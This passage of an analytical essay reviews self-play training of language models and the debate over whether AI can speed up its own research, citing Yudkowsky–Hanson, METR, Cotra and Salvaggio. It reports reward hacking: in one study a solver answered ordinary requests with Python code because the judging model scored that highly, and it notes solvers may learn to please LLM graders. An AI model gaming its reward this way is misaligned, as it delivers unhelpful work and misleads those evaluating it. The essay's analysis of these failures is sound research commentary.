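Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, began with a fully zero-sum contest, in which the proposer earned whatever the solver lost. The tasks were open-ended instructions, so another model had to score the answers, which makes this a judged reward. Some runs degenerated into nonsense. In these runs, the solver often answered most requests with Python code, whether or not that was helpful, because the scoring model gave it high scores. Kuba and colleagues solved this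 by adding a score for the quality of the exchange to both players' rewards, which meant the game was no longer zero-sum. Training then remained stable. The resulting three-billion-parameter model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, almost the same as the 40.9% for a model trained on an existing set of instructions.

The most important safeguard may be a strict filter on which of the proposer's tasks enter training, rather than better rewards, according to *Survive or Collapse* (2026). Training with the filter was stable under every reward the researchers tried, including one based only on whether the solver's answers agreed with one another, but no reward prevented collapse without it.

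In theorem proving, a program can check every step of a proof, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that proposers tend to produce theorems that are complicated but not fundamental, which is a mathematical version of Brown's objection. They also prove that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are sufficiently well connected to one another and the proposer moves between neighbouring ones in a suitably random way. This guarantee applies outside zero-sum games, but it depends on assumptions about how mathematics is structured and how well the trained prover performs.

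Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play on theorems for much longer than earlier work, generating more than six billion tokens. They found that when the solver's attempts become too similar, the proposer has little to learn from. This fits the group-relative formula, since attempts that all succeed or all fail provide no information. To keep training going, they changed the solver's objective, based new tasks on problems the solver had not yet solved, and added a reward for task quality.

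The self-play experiments described here used models that are small by current standards, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how well the method works in the strongest systems.

### Whether this is really self-play

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that researchers should think of proposer–solver training as a way for a model to make its own training data. They point out that many such systems soon stop improving or get worse. In a conference presentation, Liu, Qi and colleagues put this under the heading "Not Real Self-Play", on the grounds that the game is not zero-sum, has no Nash equilibrium and is more like an automatic curriculum. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.)

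The point about equilibria is too strong, because general-sum games can have them, as the example of the two cars showed. But reaching one does not guarantee that the solver will get better at something useful. A system whose task-setter is a copy of itself counts as self-play in the sense used here, but it won't necessarily keep improving.

The more important question is where new knowledge comes from. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a model gains no new information about the world by only rearranging what is already in its parameters, although computation can turn some of that information into a form the model can learn from. They recommend giving the model outside sources, increasing its size or thinking time as training continues, and improving the proposer and the checker along with the solver. Wei and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment in which a person with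 only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not the knowledge contained in real codebases.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how much a system can learn without any human examples. They started with two randomly initialised networks: a generator that writes small programs and a learner that tries to predict the programs' output. They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but saw that this had the same flaw as setting long multiplications, because random noise is extremely hard to predict and contains nothing to learn.

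They instead rewarded output that would push the learner's parameters further in the direction they had moved during the more recent half of training. The idea is that the effects of learning reusable patterns add up over time, unlike the effects of noise. The generator began to produce recognisable mathematics, and by round 512 it had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence. A sample of 164 million random programs contained none.

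The learner also became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although neither network had trained on any of them. The researchers used some real text and DNA data, but only to choose the training settings. Practice on random programs helped much less, which suggests that adapting the generator to the learner was important. For text and code, however, practice on artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play.

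The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with seven billion for the model in *Absolute Zero*. Nobody yet knows whether the results hold at larger sizes. Cowsik and colleagues do not expect the method to replace human data. Self-play of this kind can teach general patterns such as copying and repetition, but a system must interact with a particular world to learn facts about it.

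## AI research and the intelligence-explosion debate

If AI systems have to interact with the world to learn facts about it, that might limit how fast they can improve. Two long-standing opponents argued about this in 2017, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated for years whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought it unlikely because he believed broad ability depends on much accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which no single laboratory could supply.

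In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Its design was simple, and one laboratory had built it without a market of specialist suppliers. Go programs had also gone from having no real chance against professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

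He granted that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but noted that people still took centuries to learn it. He argued that anyone who expects slower progress elsewhere must therefore assume that the real world contains many facts, or "empirical bits", that are hard to learn even for a system that can outdo centuries of human learning in three days. He asked sceptics to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

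Hanson replied that the debate was about ability across the whole range of tasks in an economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. But engineers solve most practical problems by combining many tools, and managing the combination is the hard part. The best evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be would come from systems that are already broadly capable, such as the human brain. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, though he agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

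Language models have since provided some of the evidence Hanson wanted. One network trained to predict text can write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, which favours Yudkowsky's view that simple methods can achieve a lot. Progress has also been much faster than Hanson estimated. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, its best model at the time could complete tasks that take people 12 hours.

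But these models became broadly capable by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge AlphaGo Zero did without. Hanson was right that this knowledge matters, though he seems to have underestimated how easily one system could absorb it.

The facts that remain hard to learn are the ones nobody has written down. In AI research, these include whether a new training method works in a very large model. A system can learn this only by experiment, so it matters whether a program can score the result and how long the experiment takes.

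### Which parts of AI research have a clean reward

Many results in AI research are numbers, such as training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), the time a piece of code takes to run on a chip, and the percentage a model scores on a benchmark. But no program can reliably score the choice of a research problem, the interpretation of an ambiguous result, or what researchers call taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

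Anthropic has measured its models' progress on one scorable task. It gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

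Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the more open problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

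Research judgment is much harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had erred, so these results don't show that the model has better judgment than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, although it depends on the judge's assessments.

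Even a clean reward doesn't help much if it takes weeks to arrive. Brown told Latent Space that a model that takes three weeks to answer takes at least three weeks to evaluate. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need the result of one before choosing the next. He considered this the strongest case for expecting slow progress, especially in fields like drug discovery, where it takes a long time to learn whether a treatment extends life.

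AlphaZero could play more than a thousand games of chess a second. Training a large language model takes far longer, so researchers test ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones. The agents' method for supervising stronger models, for example, did not carry over well. This obstacle would remain even if every part of AI research could be scored exactly.

### Training on a judge's scores

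When no program can check the work, training needs a reward based on judgment. Brown thinks the sceptics underestimate what is already possible with such rewards. He pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. It works well and is popular even though there is no easily verifiable measure of a good report, which he called an "existence proof".

Deep Research shows that a model trained by reinforcement learning can do well at a messy task like writing research reports, but not which rewards made that possible. The model may have learned from judged reports, or it may have carried over skills from problems with checkable answers. Either would count against the claim that nothing transfers to messy work, but only the first would show that judged rewards can replace clean ones.

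Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tested judged rewards directly. Their system has a proposer, a solver and a judge, a separate model that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The solver earns this score, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for repeating similar tasks. Because of this penalty and a check on task format, Chu and colleagues call the game "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most.

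A judge that never changes limits how far the solver can improve, because the solver eventually reaches a level at which the judge can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones. But a judge that learns from its own rankings may reinforce its own biases. Chu and colleagues instead trained the judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, since only the solver has practised answering.
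- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should beat the solver's answer in one go.

With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and solver, the average score on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8, but reached 16.4 when the judge never changed. On checkable tasks, the score rose from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 52.7 with the unchanging judge. The full system kept improving for all ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked after two rounds.

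Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the assumptions behind the judge's training. Claude rated the solver's answer better than the proposer's 88% of the time at first, and about 66% of the time as the tasks became harder. It rated the assembled answer better only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, but this rate later rose to between 70% and 80%. Many of the judge's early training examples were therefore wrong, yet the system still improved.

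The gains on open-ended tasks were also uneven. Most came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. On the hard prompts of another, Arena-Hard, the score rose only from 2.5 to 4.8. Language models grade these benchmarks, so a solver may partly be learning what such graders reward. In an extreme case, Kuba and colleagues' solver answered ordinary requests with Python code because this earned high scores. The "zero data" in the paper's full title also needs qualifying, since the judge started as an existing model that had already learned to rate answers.

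Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, came closer to real research. Their tasks included testing a stock-trading strategy and comparing models for protein design, and each required working code and a written report. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a plan for dividing the task among copies of itself, carried it out, compared the result with its previous best and revised the plan. Once it had settled on a plan for a task, it made 18 attempts and ranked them. Lee and colleagues trained the model to imitate the best attempts, then repeated the process. The training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so it isn't self-play in the usual sense, but it relies on the same assumption that a model can judge its own progress.

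GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training, graded the final results. On three new tasks, they rated the trained model's work higher than the original model's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two, excluding ties. The model's own judgments also became more accurate, matching the outside graders' 93% of the time, up from 73%. A model that had only learned to overrate its own work would not have improved in both ways.

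Three tasks is a very small sample, however, and GPT-5.5 had also written them. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but barely changed on DSBench, a data-science test. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, roughly within the margin of error.

Both experiments suggest that a model can improve for at least a few rounds through rewards from a judge or examples it chose itself. They do not show that the judge would remain reliable for thousands of rounds, or on research that neither people nor stronger models know how to assess.

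### Faster research without self-play

AI can speed up AI research by writing code and running experiments for people, regardless of how it was trained. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if self-play turned out to be useless outside board games.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

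The work that people keep for themselves limits the overall gain. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. With f at 80% and k at 52, this is about 4.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the result would be only 5. With f at 95%, the limit would be 20. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from many small improvements, and that choosing the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without ever acquiring good taste.

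The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR estimated the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

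METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR (2026) discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

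Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If the two normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. Cotra assumed that the rate of discovery is proportional to

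√(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling the rate of discovery takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra also allowed for good ideas becoming harder to find, and arrived at a very uncertain figure of about 10 times as much labour for a doubling. Such a large gain in labour only doubles progress because the model accounts for costly experiments. The answer also depends heavily on METR's main estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same assumptions imply only about 3 times as much labour, before any allowance for harder ideas.

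METR's report led many observers to expect faster progress. Cotra wrote that, taken at face value, it implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. Her post relies on METR's report, so it adds no independent evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic had removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. He also quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. That forecast, too, depends on one company's figures and on the trend continuing.

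### A current sceptic's case

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disputes this reading of the evidence. METR relied on benchmarks, which can only include problems that work as test questions, usually ones a program can mark. Developers also train models on this kind of problem, using verifiable rewards. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains are real and that code is checkable, but the gains do not show that models are improving at the other tasks they would need to do to drive their own progress.

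Salvaggio also doubts that the process could sustain itself. AI agents are usually copies of one model, so when left alone they tend to choose similar tasks and repeat themselves. Continued improvement would require varied input and a signal that could replace human judgment at every stage of the work. He argues that current models cannot produce equally good signals at every stage.

His main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. Its research questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. AI agents had to design and run their own experiments to answer these questions, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research. They made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

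This is stronger evidence about research judgment than any benchmark score, because the questions were open and the graders had worked on them. Self-play also supports the worry about repetition, since training stalled once a solver's attempts became too similar. But copies of one model can still be useful to one another. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the outside graders preferred work by several copies with different roles to work by a single copy in 85% of comparisons. The teams wrote about 2.4 times as much text, but the graders still preferred their work 80% of the time among ten pairs of similar length.

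The study tested agents working alone, whereas the acceleration at Anthropic came from agents working under human direction. Salvaggio's argument is therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI has made research faster. It is a stronger argument against an intelligence explosion. As long as people make the important decisions, the speed-up is limited, and Cotra's model implies that AI must contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. An explosion would probably require AI to take over much of the judgment too, and there is still little evidence that it can.
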